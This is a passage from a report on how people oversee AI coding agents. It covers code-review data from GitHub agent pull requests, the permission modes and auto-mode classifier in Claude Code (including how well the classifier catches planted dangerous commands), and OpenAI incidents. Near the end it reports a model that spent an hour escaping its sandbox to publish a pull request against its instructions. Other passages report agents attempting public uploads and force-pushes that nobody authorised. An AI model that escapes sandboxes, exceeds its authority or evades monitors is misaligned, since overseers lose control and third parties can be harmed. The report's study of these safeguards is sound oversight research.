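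The main problem is that developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, or 20% overall. If she withholds those two from the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

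Developers also sometimes abandoned tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of hers. If people give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Others switched to unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR is considering giving all developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding the ones best suited to AI. CentaurEval did this, but its participants worked on artificial problems, whereas METR's worked on projects they knew well. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but then even more AI enthusiasts might refuse to join.

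Even without these problems, a trial that compared developers with and without AI would show only augmentation. To test for synergy, researchers would also have to give similar tasks to an agent working alone, then have maintainers judge all the results without knowing who produced them. Judging quality matters because some developers told METR that their code quality, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, differed when they used AI.

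### The dispute over "teammate"

Treating AI as a peer also affects who takes the blame when the work goes wrong. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates, partners or collaborators. In a book passage republished in *Hitting the Books*, he argues that computers are very different from people because they bear no legal or moral responsibility. He prefers "tele-bots", meaning devices that people control. In an earlier article, Shneiderman (2021) also rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility.

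Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" obscures that responsibility. In peer collaboration on the slow web service, the engineer and the AI seem equal because they check each other's work, but only the engineer and her employer can be held accountable if customers pay the wrong price.

An article in Communications of the ACM defends the term "co-pilot" as a compromise. A co-pilot does skilled work, but the pilot assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's duties and is ultimately responsible for the flight. This arrangement is close to Feng and colleagues' collaborator role, in which the user can take over at any time.

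Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, treats "teammate" as a standard that most current assistants don't meet. An AI teammate would need to draw on the project's whole history, explain its choices in terms an engineer can check, and work in ways that people can inspect and interrupt. In Melo's example, a payment service has started to reject some refunds. The AI teammate traces the fault to a particular change, follows the project's rule for storing amounts of money, and names the test that now covers the problem. It also asks the developer to confirm one assumption it couldn't check.

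Melo agrees that people should stay in control, but argues that they can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. If agents spread a task over more steps than a developer can inspect, she may take the blame for a failure she had no way to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Naming a responsible human is therefore not enough, because an engineer who approves a change also needs the time and information to reject it.

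Melo wants agents to keep records that would help divide responsibility among "the developer, the tooling, and the team". Shneiderman's objection applies here, because a record can show that a tool caused a fault, but the tool can't be held responsible for it, though its vendor or whoever decided to use it might be. Melo's requirements are sensible, but they don't depend on what the agent is called, since a tool could also cite its evidence and keep a log.

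An experiment could partly settle whether the word "teammate" does any harm. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same agent, call it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and plant errors in its work. They could then count the errors each group missed and time how long developers took to reach an informed judgement about a suggestion, which is one of the measures Melo proposes. If the developers with a "teammate" decided faster and missed more of the errors, teams would have a practical reason to avoid the word.

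## Who reviews and merges the code that agents submit on GitHub

Public GitHub projects record who opened, reviewed and merged each pull request, so researchers can look for signs that the people responsible for an agent's change examined it before it was merged.

### From task to merge

An agent's cache for the slow web service would go through up to seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
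|---|---|---|
| Task | An engineer describes the problem | Narrow the task, or keep it for herself |
| Work | The agent edits a separate copy of the code (a branch) and runs tests | Watch, stop the agent, or approve its commands one at a time |
| Opening | The agent opens a pull request, and automated checks run | Close it unread, or ask a colleague to review it |
| Review | A person or another AI system comments, approves or requests changes | Read the code and try it out |
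| Revision | The agent changes the code | Direct the changes, or make them herself |
| Merge | A person or a program merges the pull request | Merge it, close it or leave it waiting |
| Release | Customers start using the cache | Undo the change |

Many pull requests skip some of these steps. Chung and Hassan (2026) explain in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that a project's branch protection rules can require an approving review or passing tests and can limit who may merge, but that administrators can often bypass these rules. (This is Safwat Hassan, not the Hassan of the driving-style levels.) A project can also have pull requests merge automatically once the checks pass. The last human decision about the cache may then be someone's choice of settings months before the agent wrote the code.

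### AIDev and the acceptance gap

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, the first large dataset of pull requests by coding agents. It contains 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories, collected up to 22 June 2025. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Codex wrote 90% of them, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks before collection ended.

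Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests from popular repositories with 6,628 human pull requests from the same repositories. They report merges as a share of all pull requests, including those still open. The acceptance rates below exclude open pull requests.

| Author | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Acceptance rate | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
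| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% | 17.2 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% | 2.2 hours |

People did better than every agent, whether or not open pull requests are counted as failures. Copilot ranks last among the agents only if they are counted that way; among decided pull requests, it did slightly better than Devin.

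The agents produced work much faster than human developers. Copilot finished half of its jobs within 13 minutes, and one developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 of their own in the previous three years. Projects merged Codex's pull requests in a median of 18 minutes. Li and colleagues worry that such speed may reflect superficial review. Developers may instead have read the code before the pull request was opened, in which case most of the review would not appear in the log.

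Part of the acceptance gap probably comes from who submits the work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev and found that attributes of the submitter mattered most to whether a project merged them, for both human and agent work. To account for this, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code against 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others, a gap of 7 percentage points, compared with 21 for Claude Code in the table.

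Watanabe and colleagues also found that about 45% of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed revision before the merge, compared with about 42% of the human ones, and nearly half of the revised ones needed bug fixes. So review was still catching faults in early 2025. Projects rejected agents' work more often because of the context (somebody had a different solution, or the change was too big) than because of bad code.

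### Who starts the work and who merges it

Several papers from 2026 use a later version of AIDev, whose data is older than the papers. In one of them, by Chung and Hassan, over 90% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025. They reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests, from the first commit (a saved change to the code) to the merge or closure. They counted whoever made the first commit as the initiator and whoever performed the merge as the approver, then used account types and names to classify each as a person or an agent.

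Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests for Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started more than 95% of those for Codex and Claude Code. Chung and Hassan conclude that the first three tools work as collaborators and the other two as assistants, but the split may partly reflect whose account the commits are made under. In AIDev, Devin's work is identified by its own bot account and Claude Code's by a line of text crediting Claude as co-author, so an agent that wrote an entire change under its user's name would look like an assistant.

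People performed almost all of the merges. Bots performed 54 (0.24%), and a person had completed a review before 33 of those. The other 21 had no recorded review. The logs show which account performed a merge but not who decided on it, so a person may have set up some of these merges in advance. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as the maximum number of merges that agents could have made on their own authority. That limit holds only if agents don't merge under people's accounts, since an agent using its user's login would appear as a human approver.

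### What a human merge proves

A human merge shows at least that somebody with permission allowed the change. Chung and Hassan point out that a recorded review shows little more, because their data doesn't distinguish a thorough reading from a 30-second "looks good to me". About three-quarters of Codex's pull requests were merged without a recorded review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found no human comments on 84% of them. 61% had no comments at all, and another 23% had comments only from AI systems. People performed almost all the merges, but left no visible sign of review on most pull requests.

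In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans', so it isn't clear that people neglect agents' work in particular. The study also counts a silent approval as no review.

The content of the comments differs more. On agents' pull requests in those shared repositories, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. This makes comment counts a poor measure of scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied draw more comments than human ones, although those from all five merge faster on average. The extra comments are some evidence against rubber-stamping (approving changes without really examining them), but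 some may just be instructions.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. Even so, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for human-only work, and that would make more sense for AI-assisted work too, because a newcomer is less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

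### Whether reviewers become less careful

Even a reviewer who starts out wary may relax after dozens of good changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate* using 11,429 AIDev reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
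|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second gives a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

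Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Later agent pull requests weren't smaller, either. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most, which Yu and colleagues wouldn't expect if reviewers had merely learned that the agents deserved more trust.

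But approval rates could also rise and comments per review fall if the agents improved. A "review" here can be an approval, a request for changes or a comment, and one pull request can receive several. Suppose a reviewer comments on an agent's change twice, writing one line comment each time, and then approves it without further comment. Her approval rate is 33%, with 0.67 line comments per review. If a better agent needs only one round of comments, her approval rate rises to 50% and her line comments fall to 0.5 per review, even though she reads just as carefully as before.

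The human pull requests can't rule out improving agents as the explanation, because better agents wouldn't improve human code. Yu and colleagues also found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which seems to count against this explanation. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the two effects are hard to separate with a median of 17 reviews per person. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, as Anderson did at KubeStellar. Experience would then affect approvals without reviewers becoming less careful.

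*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, weakens the case for habituation. Four measures of wording did not show comments becoming vaguer and more repetitive, which the researchers had expected to happen as reviewers lost interest. The comments did drift in style from person to person, but a program that used this drift to tell early comments from late ones scored 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "late", so a team couldn't rely on it to catch an inattentive reviewer.

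Both papers acknowledge that they do not measure the code's quality. Researchers could measure it by giving new reviewers a mix of changes approved early and late, without saying which were which, and counting the faults. They would also need to plant faults in new changes, because a better agent could make up for a less careful reviewer. Without these tests, the 14.5-point increase shows that reviewers approved changes more often, but not that they were wrong to do so.

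### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most recent detailed evidence comes from a company rather than open-source projects. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software business told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

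At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. Comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI at April 2026 usage levels, though they consider the exact size uncertain.

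The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests with a review in which a person wrote something fell from 39% to 21%.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. On that scale, the number that got a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one quadrupled, from about 61 to 245.

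Trust in AI doesn't seem to be the main reason human review became rarer. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review than the others. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had begun reviewing. Human review declined for all code, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

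He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. In the same example, the number of unmerged pull requests therefore rose from 9 to about 47, though some of these may still have been open when the study ended rather than rejected or abandoned.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is decent evidence that the company didn't start releasing large numbers of changes so broken that somebody had to withdraw them. It's weaker evidence about quality in general, for several reasons:

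- **Volume.** If 2% of pull requests are reverts both before and after, the company goes from 2 to about 6 for every 100 it used to handle. Customers are affected by the number of failures, not the percentage.
- **Other repairs.** Engineers can fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.
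- **Unnoticed faults.** A cache that shows the wrong price only at the end of a quarter won't cause a revert until somebody spots it, and fewer people were reading the code.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix a bug soon after merging AI-authored code. After accounting for how busy the developers were, the researchers found that they were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature. But this check counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it would exclude an on-call engineer's fix to a colleague's code.

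### Ten changes a day become forty

People stop reading the code when agents submit more changes than a team has time to review. If a team has five hours a day for review and receives ten changes, it can spend 30 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to forty, it can spend only seven and a half. That is enough time to check a spelling correction, but not a change to a price cache, where the reviewer has to think of every way a price can change.

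If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the team can do only 15 a day. To review all forty that carefully, it would need more than 13 hours. Otherwise it has to compromise:

| Choice | Minutes per reviewed change | Merged unread each day | Waiting after 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all forty quickly | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Read 15 carefully and merge the rest | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Read 15 carefully and hold the rest | 20 | 0 | 500 |

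Repeat reviews make the shortage worse. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If each change had previously needed one round, the seven and a half minutes would shrink to less than seven per round.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, and almost a third of pull requests had no human review. Pull requests that received written comments took longer to merge. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of them took at least 114 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 before the rush. The company's overall times later recovered, mainly because more pull requests were merged without written comments.

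AI reviewers can do some of the code review, but they may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. In AIDev, Copilot's review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. A team that relies on automated review should at least test how many known faults its reviewer catches.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose checking what people understand instead of counting their approvals. They report that in leading open-source AI projects, output has grown while human review comments per line of code have declined. In the proposed audits, an independent examiner would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would pause its development and any release that depends on it until they could.

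Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for companies that build advanced AI, but a smaller team could use the idea. An hour of audits a week would take 4% of the example team's review time. In an audit, an engineer who had approved the cache in seven minutes might have to explain how it removes old prices. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully just because they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

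## From approving each command to automated checks in Claude Code

Code review happens after an agent finishes a change, but the agent can do damage earlier, while it edits files, installs software and runs commands. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which requires a person to approve an action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show these prompts for most actions by default, but it now starts most sessions with an automated check instead. Anthropic has published a good deal of data on how people behaved under both systems.

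### Four ways to grant permission

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands. An engineer who asks it to cache product prices might approve an edit to the pricing code, then the command that runs the tests, then another edit, then the tests again.

Users can write rules that always allow, always block or always ask about particular actions. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so Anthropic points out that written instructions to Claude affect what it tries to do but not what it is allowed to do. A rule that allows only the test command saves the engineer from approving it each time, but many users allow much more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, while 5% allowed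 every command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or upload data, allowing an interpreter permits almost as much as allowing every command.

The third arrangement is to bypass the prompts with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". Only a few fixed safeguards remain, such as a check on commands that would delete the user's home directory. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, recommends the setting only in isolated environments where Claude can't harm the host computer. Even so, a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, according to the August data.

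Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides instead of the user whether to allow or block each action it reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a compromise between constant prompts and none. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions made it the default on every plan, although the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists exceptions that still start in Manual mode, including non-interactive runs.

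| Arrangement | Who decides on a command | What happens on the caching task |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The engineer, each time | She approves every edit and test run |
| Manual mode with exceptions | Her rules, then the engineer | Tests run freely, and she approves the rest |
| Bypassed prompts | Nobody, apart from a few fixed safeguards | The agent could wipe the live price database unchecked |
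| Auto mode | Her rules, then the classifier | Edits proceed, and the classifier should stop the agent from wiping the database |

In a maturity model, a team moves from a human in the loop to a human on the loop after assessing whether it is ready. Many Claude Code users made that move because the default changed. They could switch back, and those who had already chosen another default could keep it, but nobody had to show they could supervise an agent this way.

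### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode handles each action in a fixed order, which has some exceptions but works roughly like this:

1. The user's own rules apply first. Auto mode sets aside the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
2. Claude may read files and edit those inside the project without review, apart from protected files such as its own settings.
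3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

The user therefore sees a prompt after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions. Such a prompt is much more likely to warrant refusal than an ordinary one in Manual mode, so approving it out of habit would be a worse mistake.

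The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action as well as whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches", after which Claude starts deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the local copies. If the engineer says not to deploy the cache until she has looked at it, the classifier should enforce that too. But her instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a written rule is safer.

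Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and most of Claude's actions, but hides Claude's explanations and the results of those actions. This prevents Claude from swaying the classifier by arguing for a bad action, and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. The check is therefore more independent than Hassan and colleagues' Merge-Readiness Pack, which the agent assembles itself. But the classifier sometimes can't tell whether Claude looked up a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up.

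In the March version of the classifier, a fast filter flagged suspicious actions and a slower second stage rechecked them. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions.

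Auto mode doesn't check whether the code is correct. If Claude writes code that fails to clear the cache when a price changes, the classifier won't catch the bug, because ordinary edits inside the project never reach it. Someone still has to find the mistake in testing or code review. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved and from approving its own pull requests.

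That leaves more for reviewers to do. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused any of the increase, some of the time people save on permission prompts will have to go into code review. The company that He and colleagues studied was already short of reviewers.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions can both rise

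Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

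People can trust an agent more and also stop it more often, because the way they object changes. Someone who approves every action can object at the next prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. If Claude starts caching account balances in Manual mode, for example, the engineer can refuse the edit. With auto-approval, she has to notice the edit as it happens and stop Claude herself, which is more clearly an interruption than refusing an edit.

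Experienced users' greater use of auto-approval could produce the whole pattern without anybody becoming more watchful. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions manually and 21% when they don't. New users who auto-approve a fifth of their turns would then interrupt 5% of turns overall, and experienced users who auto-approve two-fifths would interrupt 9%. A difference that large between manual and auto-approved turns seems unlikely, so other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. It also notes that the default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest when they started.

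Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". They do show that experienced users hadn't walked away, but not all of them were about oversight. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Researchers can't settle which reading is better without knowing how many turns needed an interruption, since stopping 9% of turns would be excellent supervision if 10% needed it but poor supervision if 30% did.

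The same study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called these pauses an important kind of oversight, but it also says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This does little harm on a routine library update, but on the cache, Claude could guess how old a price is allowed to be instead of asking.

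The change of default also makes the February measurements harder to repeat. When most users had to turn on auto-approval themselves, doing so was at least weak evidence of trust. Now a newcomer who has never thought about permissions will run most sessions without approval prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in the August data, up from 93% in March. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue.

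The approval rate alone can't establish fatigue. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Users may also have refused less often because Claude made fewer bad requests. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting rising approvals in code review.

The growth in users' own allow-rules hints that attention did fall. The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. These rules remove the most routine prompts, so a larger share of the rest should have warranted refusal, unless Claude had improved enough to offset this. The evidence is weak, however, because Anthropic may not have calculated the two rates in the same way. A proper test has to show people a command that they ought to refuse.

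### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned such a test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study and had them work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

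The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
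| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

By these counts, the prompts would add little to auto mode. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The two therefore tended to miss the same commands, so a team that used one as a backup for the other would get less protection than it might expect.

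Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the failure doesn't depend on a long run of prompts. Perhaps they had brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or didn't understand the commands. Automation bias may also have contributed.

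Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when the command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance because they clicked faster and so got through more prompts.

### Whether the result applies to developers at work

The testers had little reason to worry about a bad command. The project wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed they couldn't do real damage in a test environment. A developer with access to her employer's live database has more to lose and knows which commands are unusual there, so she would probably catch more than 13.6%. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

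Even if developers at work blocked such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would block 54% of them, still fewer than auto mode. They would have to block them about six and a half times as often as the testers to match it.

That comparison only covers commands that are clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes are dangerous because of something the user said or didn't say. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions while working for the company's staff, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", the classifier treated the request as permission for a force-push, which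 overwrites the shared history of the code. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode, found that it missed most of the unauthorised actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

The experiment also did not measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% requires a matching figure for harmless commands. The 0.4% from March is reassuring, but it was measured on an older version and on the work of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials would be good evidence about people but much weaker evidence about the classifier, because it would have been tested repeatedly on nearly the same commands.

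Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. His caution is reasonable because Anthropic sells the product and published the results while announcing the new default. The vendor's involvement gives some protection against bias in how the sessions were run, but Anthropic still chose what to test and report.

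In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The later experiment is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people review so carefully, at least when the systems belong to someone else.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's other comparison, which used real work, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These figures cover harm at the more serious end of Anthropic's scale, such as deleting rows from a live database.

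These percentages are based only on sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. The 6.3% figure therefore means that the model graded about one in sixteen of the flagged manual sessions as ending in serious harm.

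The denominator also affects the comparison between the two modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involve serious unintended harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they flag 381 manual sessions in total and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates of harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that flagging was this uneven, but readers can't rule it out without the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

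A second problem is that users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some people switch it off for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's Claude website, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when Claude is working on production infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all of his own code, but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the risky work and could show more serious harm even if people review actions as well as the classifier does.

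The bias could also go in the opposite direction, since people may give auto mode longer tasks with more chances for a mistake. Anthropic could have learned more by delaying the August change by a month for a random half of eligible users. Comparing serious harm across all sessions in the two groups would have dealt with both problems. Anthropic could still run this trial with new accounts.

### Approving actions and approving plans

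Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts.

Part of this gap comes from what a rejection means. The option for turning down a plan reads "No, keep planning" and invites the user to say what Claude should change, so many rejections are probably requests for another draft. If users eventually approved every plan, a rejection rate of 39% would mean about two revisions for every three plans. Still, a request for a specific revision shows that the user has read at least part of the plan, which a click on "approve" doesn't show.

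The difference also fits how people divide work with Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to attribute the decisions in each session to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. A typical session had about four turns of roughly ten actions each. In manual mode, an engineer may therefore have to approve dozens of choices that she has mostly left to Claude, whereas when she reviews a plan, she is judging the decisions she mostly makes herself.

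On the slow web service, a plan might propose caching both prices and account balances for five minutes. The engineer knows that balances must always be current, and she can say so before Claude writes any code. In Manual mode without a plan, she might have to spot the same mistake in an edit to one file, among forty approval prompts.

Plans, however, are a poor guide to what an agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Nobody would have found a fault in a plan to share the report, so approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions. The evidence favours the classifier over routine prompts for those checks, at least when the danger is obvious.

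Users can also keep a few approval prompts for the actions they care about most. Auto mode still follows rules that require a person's approval, for example before Claude pushes code to a shared repository. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Users may pay more attention to prompts when they are rare, but the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on, before they had seen many prompts.

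Plan approval now matters more. When auto mode is available, the first option for accepting a plan normally starts Claude working in that mode, so the engineer may not make another decision until she reviews the pull request. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch serious mistakes. To test whether they do, a vendor could put one bad decision, such as caching the account balances, into an otherwise sensible plan and count how many developers object.

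## Incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their authority

A check on each action can stop an agent from wiping a database, but harm can also build up over dozens of actions that each look routine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI was allowing limited internal use under monitoring, but paused it after several incidents that its existing tests had not captured.

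In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, and then opening a public pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

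OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Leaving a pull request unmerged does not prevent harm when the harm is the publication itself.

### Judging a sequence of actions

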